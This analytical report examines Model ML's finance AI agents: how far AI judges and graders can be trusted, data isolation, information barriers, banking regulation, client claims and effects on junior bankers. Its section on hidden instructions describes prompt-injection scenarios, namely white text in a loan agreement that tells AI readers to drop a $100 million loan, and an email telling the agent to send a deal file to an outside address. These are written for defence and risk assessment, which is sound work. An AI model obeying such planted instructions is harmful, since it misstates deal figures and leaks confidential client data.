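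A strict judge can still be useful if it is equally strict with everything. All eight judges gave the seventh-round decks a higher average score than the first-round decks, by 5.6 to 13.9 points, so they agreed that the system had improved. They agreed much less about which of the final decks were best. On a scale where 1 means that two judges ranked the decks in the same order and 0 means that their rankings were unrelated, typical agreement fell from 0.63 in the first round to 0.30 in the seventh, partly because the later decks were closer in quality. These figures leave out Haiku, the judge that agreed least with the others.

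A judge's scores can also change over time. On 24 September 2026, Sonnet gave the fifth-round decks an average of 86.8. Five days later, it gave the same files 73.8. The researchers suspect a difference in settings, tools or the version of Sonnet that Anthropic was serving, but they couldn't identify the cause. If they had changed the system between those dates, they might have blamed the change for the drop.

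The scores varied even with the same set-up. In two of the rounds, Opus graded identical decks twice in parallel. The average rose by 2.0 points in the first of these rounds and 1.1 in the second, and Opus changed its verdict on 7 of the 34 decks.

### How large a difference has to be

Those repeated grades show how big an improvement must be before it is likely to be real. For each of the 34 pairs, the researchers subtracted the first score from the second. The differences had a standard deviation, a measure of their spread, of 4.05 points. If grading errors follow a normal distribution, 95% of them should fall within 1.96 standard deviations, which gives the smallest detectable change for one deck:

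1.96 × 4.05 = 7.9 points

If a deck scores 70 and then 76 after a revision, the judge could have produced that difference without any revision. For four other judges, whose second pass also shuffled the decks into new groups, the limit was between 13.5 and 16.1 points.

Averages are more reliable because some of the errors cancel out. For *n* independent decks, the limit is:

7.9 / √*n*

With 100 decks from each model, the smallest detectable gap falls to 0.8 points. In Model ML's results, which OpenAI published, the two best AI models for making slide decks were GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 59.9% overall, and Fable 5, which scored 59.3%. As a rough guide, if each had made 100 decks, that 0.6-point gap would be too small to distinguish from grading noise. Detecting it would take about 175 decks from each model.

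This is only an illustration, because the 4.05 comes from a different rubric and setup, and Model ML's judges may be either more or less consistent. OpenAI says the test covered hundreds of decks but doesn't give a number for each AI model. The percentages of decks ready for review would fit 150 attempts per model. That would put the limit at 0.65 points, still just above the gap.

The real limit is probably higher, because the formula assumes that the errors are independent. For the 17 decks in the presentation study, the formula gives 1.9 points, but the observed shifts in the average imply about 3.2. Scores for decks that a judge graded in the same session tended to rise or fall together. In one repeat, scores for the credit documents rose by 5.6 points while those for the acquisition documents fell slightly.

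Model ML's decks may have a similar problem. Model ML said an earlier run of its deck test covered 20 client workflows, so many of the decks presumably shared a request and source material. If a judge misreads something in one of them, it may repeat the mistake in the others. Sol and Fable 5 would also each produce different decks on a second attempt, and the formula leaves out that variation.

So it makes sense to treat the two as tied on overall quality, and a bank shouldn't switch AI models each time a new one scores half a point higher. The tie doesn't weaken Model ML's recommendation of Sol for slide decks, which rests on Sol's much lower cost.

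Model ML also showed decks to finance professionals, who found that Sol's decks needed far less rework before sharing. That could be better evidence than the overall score, depending on how many people took part and whether they knew which AI model had made each deck. The problem is smaller for workbooks because software can check the key figures and get the same result every time.

### How BankerToolBench's grader compares with bankers

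Unlike the presentation study, BankerToolBench has human grades to compare with its automated grader's scores. The grader, an AI agent called Gandalf, can open the finished files, inspect formulas and run code.

To test Gandalf, two experienced bankers independently graded work from 13 assignments, covering 1,356 criteria, and a third person settled their disagreements. Gandalf matched the settled grades 88.2% of the time, compared with 90.9% for one banker and 85.8% for the other, so it was about as reliable as a single banker. The two bankers agreed with each other on 84.6% of the criteria, but comparing Gandalf's score with that figure is less fair because it doesn't measure agreement with the settled grades.

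The automated grader erred mostly by being too lenient. It passed 19% of the criteria that the bankers had failed. The rate was 40% for following instructions and 13% for technical correctness, which matters more.

Lau and colleagues also asked bankers to choose between two pieces of work without knowing which AI model had made each. The bankers' overall preference matched the benchmark's ranking 98% of the time when the choice was between GPT-5.4 and the much weaker Grok 4, and 76% of the time when it was between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, whose average scores were about five points apart. On formatting alone, it matched 52% of the time, no better than chance. As in the presentation study, the automated grades were good at detecting large differences but much less reliable for small ones.

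In November 2026, some of the same researchers tested a newer version of Gandalf in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). They collected bankers' judgements on 2,464 criteria from 24 of the assignments. Two bankers judged each criterion and agreed 92.1% of the time, and a senior reviewer settled the rest. Gandalf was wrong on 9.2% of the criteria, a lower error rate than any of the three other graders in the main comparison.

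This grader was best at checking a figure against the request or source data, with an error rate of 4.8%. It was worst at judging visual style (16.1%) and at tracing a value from one sheet or file to another (15.4%). The other graders also had high error rates when tracing values, from 14.1% to 28.8%.

Tracing values is also much of what Model ML's AutoCheck has to do. It is designed for the job and may be considerably better at it, but these results give a bank more reason to test it on its own decks.

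The researchers also changed the AI model inside Gandalf. With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf passed 66.4% of the criteria, compared with the bankers' 66.3%, because its errors in each direction almost cancelled out. With GPT-6.1 Sol, Gandalf's error rate rose only to about 11.7%, but the share of criteria it passed fell to about 56%, because more than nine in ten of its errors came from failing criteria that the bankers had passed.

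Changing the grader would therefore lower the same files' score by about ten points, before any weighting. This adds to the doubt about MiniMax M3's reported 76% on BankerToolBench.

All the files in the November study came from two older models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-5. Many of their mistakes were probably easy to see. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder for both bankers and Gandalf to find.

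## Keeping client data and the agent's actions under control

In the buyout example, the agent missed a $100 million loan because the details were in a separate document in the data room. Suppose it now finds the loan agreement. The seller shared that document in confidence, and the private equity firm could lose the deal if it leaked. To use the document, the harness has to extract the text, store it in searchable form and send passages to an AI model. The firm then has several copies to track, and where they end up depends partly on how it installs the software.

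### Following one document

Model ML offers self-hosted, single-tenant and hybrid deployment. In a self-hosted deployment, the software runs in the client's own account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The loan agreement, the search index and the finished spreadsheet all stay in that account, and the firm chooses its region, its firewall rules and who can connect. Microsoft still owns the hardware, so "the firm's own infrastructure" here means a cloud account the firm controls.

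In the standard single-tenant deployment, Model ML runs a separate Azure environment for each client. According to Microsoft, each environment has its own private network, databases, temporary memory, file storage and message queue. Setting one up can take as little as an hour. The loan agreement leaves the firm's systems, but it is stored separately from other clients' documents.

The client can also supply its own encryption key. If the client later withdraws it, the stored copies become unreadable. The key gives much less protection while the agent is working, because the software has to decrypt the text before an AI model can read it.

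Model ML doesn't explain what its hybrid option includes. In one possible version, the documents stay in the firm's account while the agent loop runs in an environment that Model ML manages. The agent would then copy the loan agreement's passage about the $100 million into that environment every time it needed it.

| | Self-hosted | Single-tenant | Hybrid (one possible version) |
|---|---|---|---|
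| Loan agreement and search index | Firm's Azure account | Separate environment that Model ML runs | Firm's Azure account |
| Agent loop | Firm's Azure account | The same separate environment | Environment that Model ML runs |
| Passages for the AI model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

Model ML's public statements conflict on whether its staff can see a client's documents. In *Maximum security as the minimum requirement*, the company offers storage "100% isolated" from Model ML, and in its security overview it says nobody, including Model ML, can see proprietary customer data. But its privacy policy, updated in September (Model ML, 2026), lets employees open documents if the account owner authorises it, or for legal, safety or security reasons "where technically feasible". Support staff need the customer's explicit permission, and Model ML logs these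 requests.

Those exceptions are reasonable, and the stronger promise may well be true of a self-hosted system that Model ML can't log in to. For the standard deployment, though, a bank should probably assume that the privacy policy is more accurate, and check what its own contract allows.

### Sending the text to a lab's model

The last row of the table is the least clear. Model ML says AI models run within the customer's Azure boundary, so prompts (the text that the harness sends to a model) and outputs don't leave it. But the security overview also says outside AI suppliers receive some data, limited to "the input a user feeds directly into AI nodes". It says the suppliers don't store this input or train on it.

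Both descriptions could be right for different models. Microsoft offers some labs' models through Azure, so prompts to those models can stay within Microsoft's cloud. If the harness calls a lab's own servers instead, the loan agreement leaves the bank's environment.

The wording about user input also fits a chatbot better than an agent. A chatbot user knows what they have typed, but an agent fetches documents itself, so the "input" could include a hundred pages that the analyst never chose to send. The wording comes from an older Model ML privacy notice, which named OpenAI as the only AI supplier. The September 2026 policy has no section on AI suppliers. Clients can get the list of companies that process their data, but only under a confidentiality agreement.

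Routing makes the boundary harder to maintain. Model ML advertises that clients suffer no outage when a lab's service fails, because the harness can switch to another supplier. Every backup model therefore has to run inside the boundary too, or a failure could send the loan agreement to a lab the bank has never approved. The bank needs a list of permitted models that the harness can't override, and network rules that block all other destinations. If no permitted model were available, the task would then stop instead of leaking the document.

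The supplier also has to delete what it receives. It keeps cached input for a while, so a promise not to store data presumably means that nothing remains after the cache expires. There may be other exceptions. Zoom's *data governance and privacy* describes zero-retention terms with its own AI suppliers that still let them keep some content for safety purposes, such as reporting child abuse material. A bank should ask how long each supplier's cache lasts and whether anyone at the supplier could read a prompt that a safety filter has flagged.

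Running an open-weight model on the bank's own machines removes this step. The harness sends the passage to a computer the bank controls, and no lab receives it. The fine-tuned models that Model ML is developing offer this advantage as well as low cost.

The bank then has more to look after. *Why Self-Managed AI Models Are Blind Spots*, by the security software company Palo Alto Networks, points out that whoever hosts a model takes responsibility for the whole system that runs it. The IARDC, which regulates lawyers in Illinois, tells law firms to verify open-weight models before using them and knows of cases where people downloaded malicious ones from popular sites. A bank that gets its models through Model ML would depend on Model ML to verify them.

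A bank that kept its most sensitive deals away from frontier models might also get worse work on the deals it cares about most. In Model ML's own tests, no cheap model was good enough for multi-step financial analysis.

Confidential information can leave the bank even when the model runs on the bank's own machines, because Model ML also connects to Perplexity Sonar, a web search service. If the agent searches for the target's name together with "second loan" and "acquisition", the search company learns something the firm wanted to keep secret. Human analysts can make the same mistake with an ordinary search engine, but an agent may run dozens of searches that nobody reads. The bank could turn off web search for confidential projects or restrict what the agent can include in a query.

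### What the certificates cover

Model ML has an ISO/IEC 27001:2022 certificate and has had a SOC 2 Type II audit, according to General Atlantic. For the ISO certificate, an outside auditor checks that the company identifies its information security risks, chooses controls to address them, assigns responsibility for those controls and corrects what fails. The certificate covers only the parts of the business named in its scope.

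SOC 2 is an accountant's report on specific controls. In a Type I report, the auditor assesses how the controls are designed on a given date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months. For example, the auditor might pick a sample of employees who left during that period and check how quickly the company closed their accounts.

These audits are useful because ordinary failures, such as a forgotten account, can expose a deal as easily as problems specific to AI. But they cover Model ML's controls, and in a self-hosted deployment much of the security depends on settings the bank chooses, which Model ML's auditor wouldn't normally test.

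Neither audit measures the quality of the agent's work. An agent could miss the $100 million loan every time and the company could still keep its certificate. SOC 2's optional processing integrity category covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately, but the auditor tests the company's controls and doesn't judge whether a debt forecast is sensible.

Model ML shares the SOC 2 report with prospective clients under a confidentiality agreement. A bank should check which categories the report covers, which failures the auditor found, and whether the report includes the AI suppliers. These reports often exclude a company's suppliers, in which case the bank has to review them separately.

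### Training and memory

In its Series B announcement, Model ML repeats its promise not to train AI models on customer data, but also says that the agent becomes "more personalised with every interaction". Both can be true, because the agent could remember past interactions without any model being trained on them.

Training changes an AI model's parameters, so if Model ML trained a shared model on the loan agreement, traces of the agreement could surface in work for another client and would be difficult to remove. Memory is stored text and leaves the parameters unchanged. The harness might save a note that the target has a second loan and add it to a later prompt, but somebody can delete the note.

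The promise about training therefore leaves most questions about memory unanswered. Model ML manages memory for individuals, teams and organisations, so a bank needs to know who can read each kind, how long it lasts, and what happens to a banker's notes when the banker changes teams.

If the buyout falls through, the seller may ask the firm to destroy the seller's confidential documents, as confidentiality agreements often require. Deleting the loan agreement from the data room wouldn't be enough, because the search index may still contain its text, the agent's memory may mention the loan, and a call transcript may include a discussion of it. The firm would need a way to find everything that came from the document.

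Model ML's security overview lists default retention periods of 7 days for audio and video and 42 days for transcripts, citing the privacy policy. Those periods are in the older version of the policy but not in the September 2026 version, under which Model ML deletes personal data once it no longer needs it. Neither version gives a retention period for the agent's memory.

Model ML says it doesn't use customer data for "product improvements, or any other purpose", but its privacy policy lists product research and development among the uses of the personal information it collects, which can include uploaded documents. A separate data processing agreement governs the company's commitments to customers and may be stricter. A bank that wants Model ML to use its data for no other purpose should make sure that its contract says so.

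### Barriers between teams

Banks also have to keep some information from their own staff. A banker who advises on a takeover learns facts that could move a company's share price, and securities law forbids trading on them. In the United States, section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires brokers to have written policies against misusing such information. Banks therefore separate the "private side", which works on confidential deals, from the "public side", which includes traders and research analysts.

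Model ML says investment bankers, equity researchers and trading desks use its software, which puts it on both sides of this barrier. If the company in the buyout example has listed shares and hasn't disclosed its second loan, a trader who found out about the loan could make money from it.

An agent could leak the fact without showing anyone the document. Someone on the deal team might save the company's true debt in a template that the whole bank uses. Or a trader who isn't allowed to see the document might ask whether the company borrows too much, and the agent might answer, from a note in the bank's shared memory, that its published debt looks low.

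Model ML combines single-tenant deployment, which gives each bank a separate environment, with access controls tied to each employee's login. It says users see only work based on documents they have permission to open. The separate environment keeps one bank's data away from another's, but it doesn't separate two teams at the same bank. That barrier depends on the permissions, which have to cover memory, templates and search results as well as the original files. Model ML doesn't explain in its public descriptions whether they do.

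A bank could test this by putting an invented fact in a private-side file and then asking about the company from a public-side account. It would have to ask many times, since an agent can give different answers to the same question. If none of 300 independent attempts reveals the fact, the bank can be 95% confident that the leak rate is below about 1%:

1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

A leak rate just below 1% isn't very reassuring, because a thousand similar questions could still produce nearly ten leaks. The test is good for finding a broken barrier, but checking permissions before any text reaches the AI model is safer, because the model can't reveal a fact that isn't in its prompt or its training.

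### Instructions hidden in documents

An AI model receives the user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text, so it can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. Attackers exploit this weakness with a technique called prompt injection.

The loan agreement could contain a line of white text on a white background telling AI readers that the lender has cancelled the loan and that they should leave it out of all debt totals. A person wouldn't notice the line, but the agent might obey it and report $400 million of remaining debt instead of $500 million. That would raise the calculated annual return from 14.9% to 17.6%, above the firm's 15% minimum.

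A seller who tried this would be committing fraud and leaving the evidence in the data room. Email is probably the more likely route, because anyone can write to a banker, and Model ML's agent can read email and start work when a message arrives. A hidden instruction might tell it to find the current deal file and send it to an outside address. The theft works only if the agent reads the attacker's text, has access to the file and can send it out. A bank can block the theft by removing any one of these conditions.

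Model ML connects to email, cloud storage and calendars through separate applications, each with the minimum permissions it needs. This helps because a connector that can read email but not send it can't forward a deal file. But Model ML also delivers finished work by email, so some part of the system must be able to send it. The bank could limit that part to internal addresses.

The other safeguards are weaker against this attack. A source link would take the reviewer to the real loan agreement, where the white text would still be invisible. Human review could catch a strange spreadsheet but not a message the agent had already sent. Microsoft says the system provides audit trails for all activity, which could help investigators afterwards. To reconstruct an attack, they would need the text the agent had read as well as a list of its actions, and neither company says whether the trail includes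 that text. Model ML doesn't appear to have published any test of how often its agent follows hidden instructions.

Attackers can also take over an AI tool more directly. For example, someone could phone a banker, pretend to be from the IT department to get the banker's login, and then give the agent orders in the banker's name.

Most of the defence against such a theft is ordinary security, such as checking who employees are really talking to. But an agent makes a stolen login more dangerous, because a thief who can already open a banker's files could use the agent to search all of them in minutes and summarise the valuable parts.

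### When the agent acts on a mistake

An agent can also do damage without any attacker. It might misread a name and send an "Early Look" deck to the wrong deal team, or copy an incorrect debt figure into every file in a project. The harm depends on what the agent has permission to do and whether anyone can undo it. The bank can restore an earlier version of a spreadsheet, but it can't undo the disclosure once someone has read a misdirected email.

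The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, takes a similar view. In a framework for bank examiners, the OCC (2026) says that a simple agent authorized to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated AI model that only drafts internal documents. By that standard, most of Model ML's work is relatively safe, since the agent makes spreadsheets and decks and doesn't move money. The risk rises if the agent can send those files by itself or change client records.

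Model ML's main safeguard is human review. It says users can see the agent's steps and data sources, and that people sign off before work leaves the system. This should prevent many bad decks from reaching clients. But a personal agent that starts work by itself has already chosen its searches and opened files before anyone looks at the result, and a reviewer who approves the deck hasn't necessarily checked those steps.

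For actions that are hard to reverse, a bank could require approval beforehand. For others, it may be enough for someone to monitor the agent, provided they can stop it when something goes wrong. Crosman (2026), in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, described a Wolters Kluwer study that found most banks unprepared to stop an AI model that goes wrong or to report the failure. The bank should test its method for stopping the agent before it has to use it. To stop Model ML's agent, for instance, it would have to cancel tasks already under way and turn off any Signals triggers that could start new ones.

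### What supervisors ask of banks

The OCC's framework, published on 4 November 2026, uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following a recent executive order. It covers sixteen topics, including human oversight, outside suppliers, testing and record-keeping. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how advanced the technology is.

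Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the framework as a supplement to existing practices for managing risk. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that it creates no enforceable standards and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. A bank that uses Model ML would still be wise to read it, because examiners may base their questions on it.

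The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets binding rules on technology suppliers. *The 2026 Compliance Checklist for AI Agents in Banking*, by the software vendor Diagrid, lists several that matter for agents. The contract must name the countries where the supplier provides the service and processes data. If the supplier supports a critical or important function, the bank and its supervisor must also have unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and the bank must have an exit plan. Diagrid advises banks to check whether their terms with frontier labs grant any of this.

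The rules on where data is processed could limit Model ML's freedom to switch AI models, since a new supplier may process data in a country the contract doesn't mention. The stricter audit rules may not apply to a tool that only drafts pitch decks. But General Atlantic hopes Model ML will become "core to how these firms operate", and the closer it gets to that, the more likely it is that banks will have to treat it as critical.

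In its 2021 statement on outsourcing, SS2/21, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority holds banks responsible for work they give to suppliers and expects audit rights in their most important outsourcing contracts. A British bank would therefore still be responsible if Model ML, or a lab that Model ML uses, leaked details of a deal.

Record-keeping rules can conflict with deleting data quickly. SEC Rule 17a-4 requires American brokers to keep their business communications for at least three years, and the EU's MiFID II rules require firms to keep recordings of calls about client orders for five years. If the agent's transcript of a call counts as a record, the 42-day default retention period is far too short. The bank would have to copy the transcript to its own archive before it was deleted, and keep that copy confidential too.

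### The Dallas Fed survey

In Taiwanese coverage of Model ML's Series B, 何 (2026) reported in *金融AI新創獲2.5億美元B輪融資 估值衝上15億美元* that 11.4% of 70 banking respondents already limited AI agents' access to customer accounts and another 22.9% planned to within six months. 何 presented these figures as evidence of the caution that Model ML has to overcome.

The figures come from the Dallas Fed's *Banking Conditions Survey special questions, November 2026* (2026), which describes the topic only as "restrictions on AI agentic activity". PYMNTS's *Banks Draw Lines Around Customers’ AI Agents* (2026) explains that the restrictions concern access to customers' online accounts. Customers might use their own agents to check a balance or pay a bill, whereas Model ML's agents work for the bank's staff.

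Banks had reason to worry about customers' agents that autumn because they had detected some inside accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported in October that four of the largest American banks were turning away agents that logged in with a customer's details, and that outside agents could view accounts but not move money on their own.

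So the survey is poor evidence of how banks feel about Model ML. It is also small, with only 70 respondents, so 11.4% is eight people and 22.9% is sixteen.

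## What client firms report, and what it means for junior bankers

How banks use Model ML is a better guide to what they think of it. Model ML said in August 2026 that it had hundreds of institutional clients, but it has named only some of them, and most of the detail about those comes from its own announcements.

| Client | Reported use | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| FT Partners | The bank's main AI platform | Firm-wide rollout |
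| Intrepid Growth Partners | Investment memos, document analysis, sector research | Firm-wide |
| PwC | Transaction work, review of its own documents | Expanding worldwide |
| Deloitte | Document review, due diligence, deal analysis | Mergers and acquisitions practice |
| Three Hills Capital | Monthly portfolio reports, first drafts of investment memos | Several tasks across the team |
| BDO India | Automating financial work | Adopted by November 2026 |
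| HSBC, Santander, EY, Moelis | Named as clients, without details | Unknown |

FT Partners, the investment bank that led Model ML's Series A, is the best-known client with a firm-wide rollout. Model ML says the bank chose its software after comparing it with frontier models and other products built for finance. In the announcement, FT Partners' chief executive, Steve McLaughlin, says the bank expects "significant efficiency gains". He said almost the same thing when FT Partners invested in November 2025, so the quote isn't evidence that the bank has achieved those gains.

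PwC may be the largest user. Model ML says the two companies spent several months building standard and custom agents together, and that PwC is now extending them worldwide. The announcement quotes Englander but nobody from PwC. Model ML's announcement about Deloitte covers a single practice, but it quotes a Deloitte partner, Udit Gandhi, who says the software helps teams "reach better answers faster".

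With EY, Model ML has three of the Big Four accounting firms as clients, up from two in November 2025. Each of these firms is a network of separate national businesses, so a "client" could be one team in one country. BDO, a similar network, was already on Model ML's client list in August. Snaylam (2026) reported in November that BDO India had adopted the platform, in *Model ML expands AI footprint across financial services*.

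The big banks' use of Model ML is less clear. Model ML's list of announcements up to August 2026 includes HSBC Asset Management's investment and the appointment of HSBC's former chief executive as an adviser, but no deployment at HSBC itself. Yovchev names Santander as a customer, but it isn't on Model ML's own client lists. Some of the work at banks is probably still in trials. Patwardhan, Model ML's salesman in the Middle East, described a "huge willingness" in the Gulf to run pilots inside banks and consulting firms.

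Large banks also use several AI products at once. Describing its partnership with Google Cloud, HSBC says an AI assistant has cut the time its staff spend preparing for client meetings from hours to minutes, for thousands of users. Model ML sells its agents for the same job, among others.

Usage would be better evidence than a client list, because people tend to stop using a tool that wastes their time. General Atlantic reports that Model ML's daily users grew 26-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. That is fast, but the press release doesn't give the starting number, so daily users could have grown from 100 to 2,600 or from 2,000 to 52,000.

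### Time savings and who measured them

The most specific claim is about tearsheets, which are short summaries of a company. According to OpenAI, a custom tearsheet that used to take an analyst at one global asset manager about an hour now takes about five minutes. OpenAI doesn't name the asset manager, say who timed the work, or say whether the five minutes includes checking. If checking takes another 20 minutes, the saving falls from about 55 minutes to 35.

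The largest percentage comes from an unnamed deal adviser at a Big Four firm, whom Model ML quoted when it announced its Series A. The adviser said the software had "freed up over 90% capacity during review and prep stages" and was more accurate than manual work. Those stages presumably now take less than a tenth of the staff time they took before.

The time saved on a whole project depends on what share of the hours those stages took before. If review and preparation took 30% of the hours, cutting them by 90% would save 27% of the total, but if they took 10%, it would save only 9%. It is also unclear from the quote whether the adviser was describing every project or only the one where the software worked best.

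A named client, Three Hills Capital, made a more modest claim in the same announcement. Fiona Satchell, a senior managing director there, said the software had removed much of the repetitive work and left more time for analysis, but she gave no figure.

Other claims compare the time an agent takes with the time a person used to take. General Atlantic promises analysis "in minutes rather than days" in its press release. Englander told OpenAI in July 2025 that agents, without any human involvement, were already preparing quarterly earnings summaries that used to take hours. But somebody still has to check the work before a client sees it, and the comparison should include that time.

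All of these figures became public through Model ML, an investor or a supplier, and none came with an explanation of how it was measured. They may still be accurate for the tasks in question. A large saving is believable for a tearsheet, which is short and has a fixed format, but expecting the same for a long pitch deck or a financial model would be a mistake.

### When checking takes longer than drafting

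Suppose an analyst needs five hours to make a deck by hand. The agent drafts it in 10 minutes and the analyst checks it in two hours, which saves 2 hours 50 minutes.

Now suppose that 40% of the drafts turn out to be so poor that the analyst has to start again by hand. Each of those takes 7 hours 10 minutes, because the analyst has waited for the draft and checked it before doing the original five hours of work. The average saving, in minutes, is:

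300 − 10 − 120 − (0.4 × 300) = 50

The agent has cut drafting time by 97%, but the analyst's total time by only 17%. If the share of bad drafts rose to about 57%, the analyst would save no time.

Cutting the agent's drafting time from 10 minutes to five would raise the average saving only from 50 minutes to 55. If the analyst could recognise a bad draft after half an hour, the average saving would rise to 86 minutes. Source links and automatic checks could therefore be more valuable than speed, as long as they expose bad drafts early.

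The 40% is invented and probably too high for simple documents. In Model ML's own tests, even the best AI models got at least one key figure wrong in 40% of workbooks, but a person could correct many of those workbooks without starting again.

The example may also overstate the cost of checking. Someone would have reviewed a deck made by hand too, so only the extra checking should count against the agent. The cost of that checking depends on who does it. If the agent saves five hours of work by an analyst who costs the bank $100 an hour, the bank saves $500. If a more senior banker at $300 an hour then has to do two extra hours of checking, that costs $600, so the bank spends $100 more even though it saves three hours overall.

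To find out how much time the agent actually saves, a bank would have to record all the hours spent between a request and an approved file, including time spent on discarded drafts. It could then compare that total with the hours for similar work done without the agent.

### The claim that agents earn money

In November 2026, as Dina reported, Englander went further and said that the agents now help banks earn money as well as save time. They could plausibly do this by helping firms find new business. For wealth managers, who look after rich people's investments, Model ML says its software can rank potential clients, recommend whom to call first and produce the pitch. Model ML also says that i5 Invest, which advises technology companies on mergers and acquisitions, is using the agents to look for new business.

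Agents used in these ways might bring in revenue, but a bank would still have to work out whether they had. Suppose a team makes 100 pitches a year, wins 10 of them and earns $2 million from each, for a total of $20 million. If agents let the team make 130 pitches and it still wins one in ten, it earns another $6 million.

The extra pitches probably go to less promising clients, though. If the team wins only 8% of its pitches, it averages 10.4 deals and earns only $0.8 million more. Competitors can buy agents too. If every bank makes 30% more pitches, companies won't do 30% more deals, so much of one bank's gain will come at another's expense.

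The most convincing test would be to give the agents to half of a bank's teams, chosen at random, and compare the fees that each half brings in. It would need a lot of pitches. Suppose the agents really do raise the share of successful pitches from 10% to 12%. For an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual 5% significance level, the number of pitches needed in each half is roughly:

7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.02² ≈ 3,800

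Few banks could collect that many pitches quickly, and a takeover can take many months to go from first pitch to fee. A larger effect, such as a rise from 10% to 15%, would be much easier to detect, requiring about 680 pitches in each half.

A simpler method is to look for deals that began when an agent alerted bankers to something none of them had noticed. This would at least show that the agents had found some business, but it would be a less reliable measure of how much, because a banker might have spotted the same opportunity a week later.

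Some banks publish a value for their AI. Santander reports €35 million of "business value" from AI in the first quarter of 2026 and expects more than €200 million for the full year. The full-year figure is about €1,100 for each of the 185,000 employees who have access to AI. But these figures cover all of the bank's AI, and "business value" may include lower costs as well as higher income. To support Englander's claim, a client would have to publish a figure for Model ML's agents alone and explain how much of the money it would have earned anyway.

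### How many juniors a bank needs

If agents save time, a bank can take on more work with the same staff or do the same work with fewer people. The average saving of 50 minutes on a five-hour task is one-sixth of the time. If analysts saved that much on everything they do, about 83 of them could do the work of 100, and the bank would need 20% more work to keep all 100 busy.

When a pitch takes less work to prepare, senior bankers may ask for more pitches, or for three versions of the same one. But they may also ask juniors for less. Mahmoud Khliefat, who heads investment banking at the data company London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), expects senior bankers to start getting some data themselves, he says in *How AI could rewire the investment banking workflow*, an article LSEG paid for.

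Some of Model ML's users say they get more done without a bigger team. According to Model ML, the investment firm West Lane Capital Partners says the software gives it the resources of a much larger institution while its team stays small. Englander said six people using an early version at the brothers' family office felt as though they had the leverage of sixty.

A firm that grows like this doesn't have to lay anyone off. The effect on juniors comes from jobs it never advertises, which are hard to count. Model ML's announcements about FT Partners, PwC and Deloitte don't mention hiring.

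A bank's total headcount isn't much help either. Suppose a bank with 100,000 employees normally hires 1,000 new analysts a year and cuts that to 700. Students who want to become bankers would have 30% fewer places there, but the bank's headcount would fall by only 0.3%. The size of each year's analyst class is a better measure, though it reacts slowly. Large banks often fill these jobs from internships they recruit for more than a year ahead, so the analysts who started in 2026 mostly got their places before the current agents existed.

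### What the national studies can show

The broader evidence is about young workers in general. In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In *Generative AI* (October 2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount.

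These results are consistent, since an employer that needs fewer people can often stop hiring before it has to dismiss anyone. Neither figure is specific to investment banks.

The American figure of 19% is a gap in employment between two groups, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Part of the gap could come from employment growth among the peers. If both groups had started at the same level and employment among the peers had since grown by 10%, a 19% gap would mean that employment in the exposed jobs had fallen by about 11% (1.10 × 0.81 = 0.89).

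Comparing more exposed jobs with less exposed ones helps rule out causes that affect every job equally, such as a general recession, but not causes that happen to affect the exposed jobs more. For example, interest rates rose sharply in 2022, which made borrowing for takeovers more expensive and reduced the number of deals. Investment banks would have needed fewer analysts even without AI chatbots.

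Measures of AI exposure usually describe what AI could do in an occupation, not whether a particular employer has bought it or whether it works. An employer might also hire fewer juniors because it expects AI to replace them soon, which would be an effect of AI in a sense but wouldn't show that the software can do the job.

AI has probably contributed to the weaker demand for young workers in jobs exposed to it, and much of a junior banker's work looks exposed. The studies can't show how many analyst jobs Model ML or its competitors have removed. A bank could find out more by giving the agents to some teams a year before others, then comparing how many analysts each team asked for. It couldn't make this comparison if every team got the agents at once.

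### Whether juniors still learn the job

In its article, LSEG describes routine banking work as training for juniors and asks whether AI could end this apprenticeship. The argument is that people learn judgement by doing the work. An analyst who has built dozens of financial models by hand knows which assumptions matter and where companies tend to hide debt.

In the buyout example, someone who had read widely in the data room was most likely to notice the missing loan. If agents do that reading, fewer people will know enough to catch the agents' errors.

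Patwardhan replies, in his interview with Yovchev, that the time saved lets people develop judgement. He says investors can think about an industry or question a fund manager more closely when they aren't worrying about "the third footnote on slide 68". Carlo Campajola, a lecturer at University College London, makes a similar case in LSEG's article. He expects juniors to need less skill at building models from scratch and more at supervising AI workflows and challenging their output.

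Patwardhan is surely right about the footnote. Moving logos around doesn't teach anyone much about companies. But reading a loan agreement or working out why a forecast doesn't balance probably does, and Model ML's agents take on those tasks too. Campajola's version also leaves open how junior bankers would gain the skill, because it is hard to challenge a financial model without knowing how to build one.

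Model ML says that analysts and associates at InterAlpen, an investment firm that has used its software since 2024, now do less drafting and more editing. Juniors can learn a lot from editing if they have to explain why a number is wrong, but much less if they only click through the items the software has flagged.

A bank could keep some of the old training by having new analysts build their first few LBO models by hand. It could then give them drafts with planted mistakes, such as a missing loan, and see which ones they catch. This would also show the bank how good its human review is.

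The difficulty is who pays to train juniors. Traditionally, they learn by doing work the bank needs anyway. Once an agent does that work, training becomes a separate cost, and many analysts leave after two or three years, taking their training with them. Hiring experienced people may be cheaper for a bank, but that works only while other firms still train them.

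## What the $1.5 billion price assumes

Investors in Model ML's new shares are betting on how much banks and consulting firms will pay for its agents over many years. A startup's valuation is the price of one new share multiplied by the total number of shares. Companies can quote this figure with or without the new money included.

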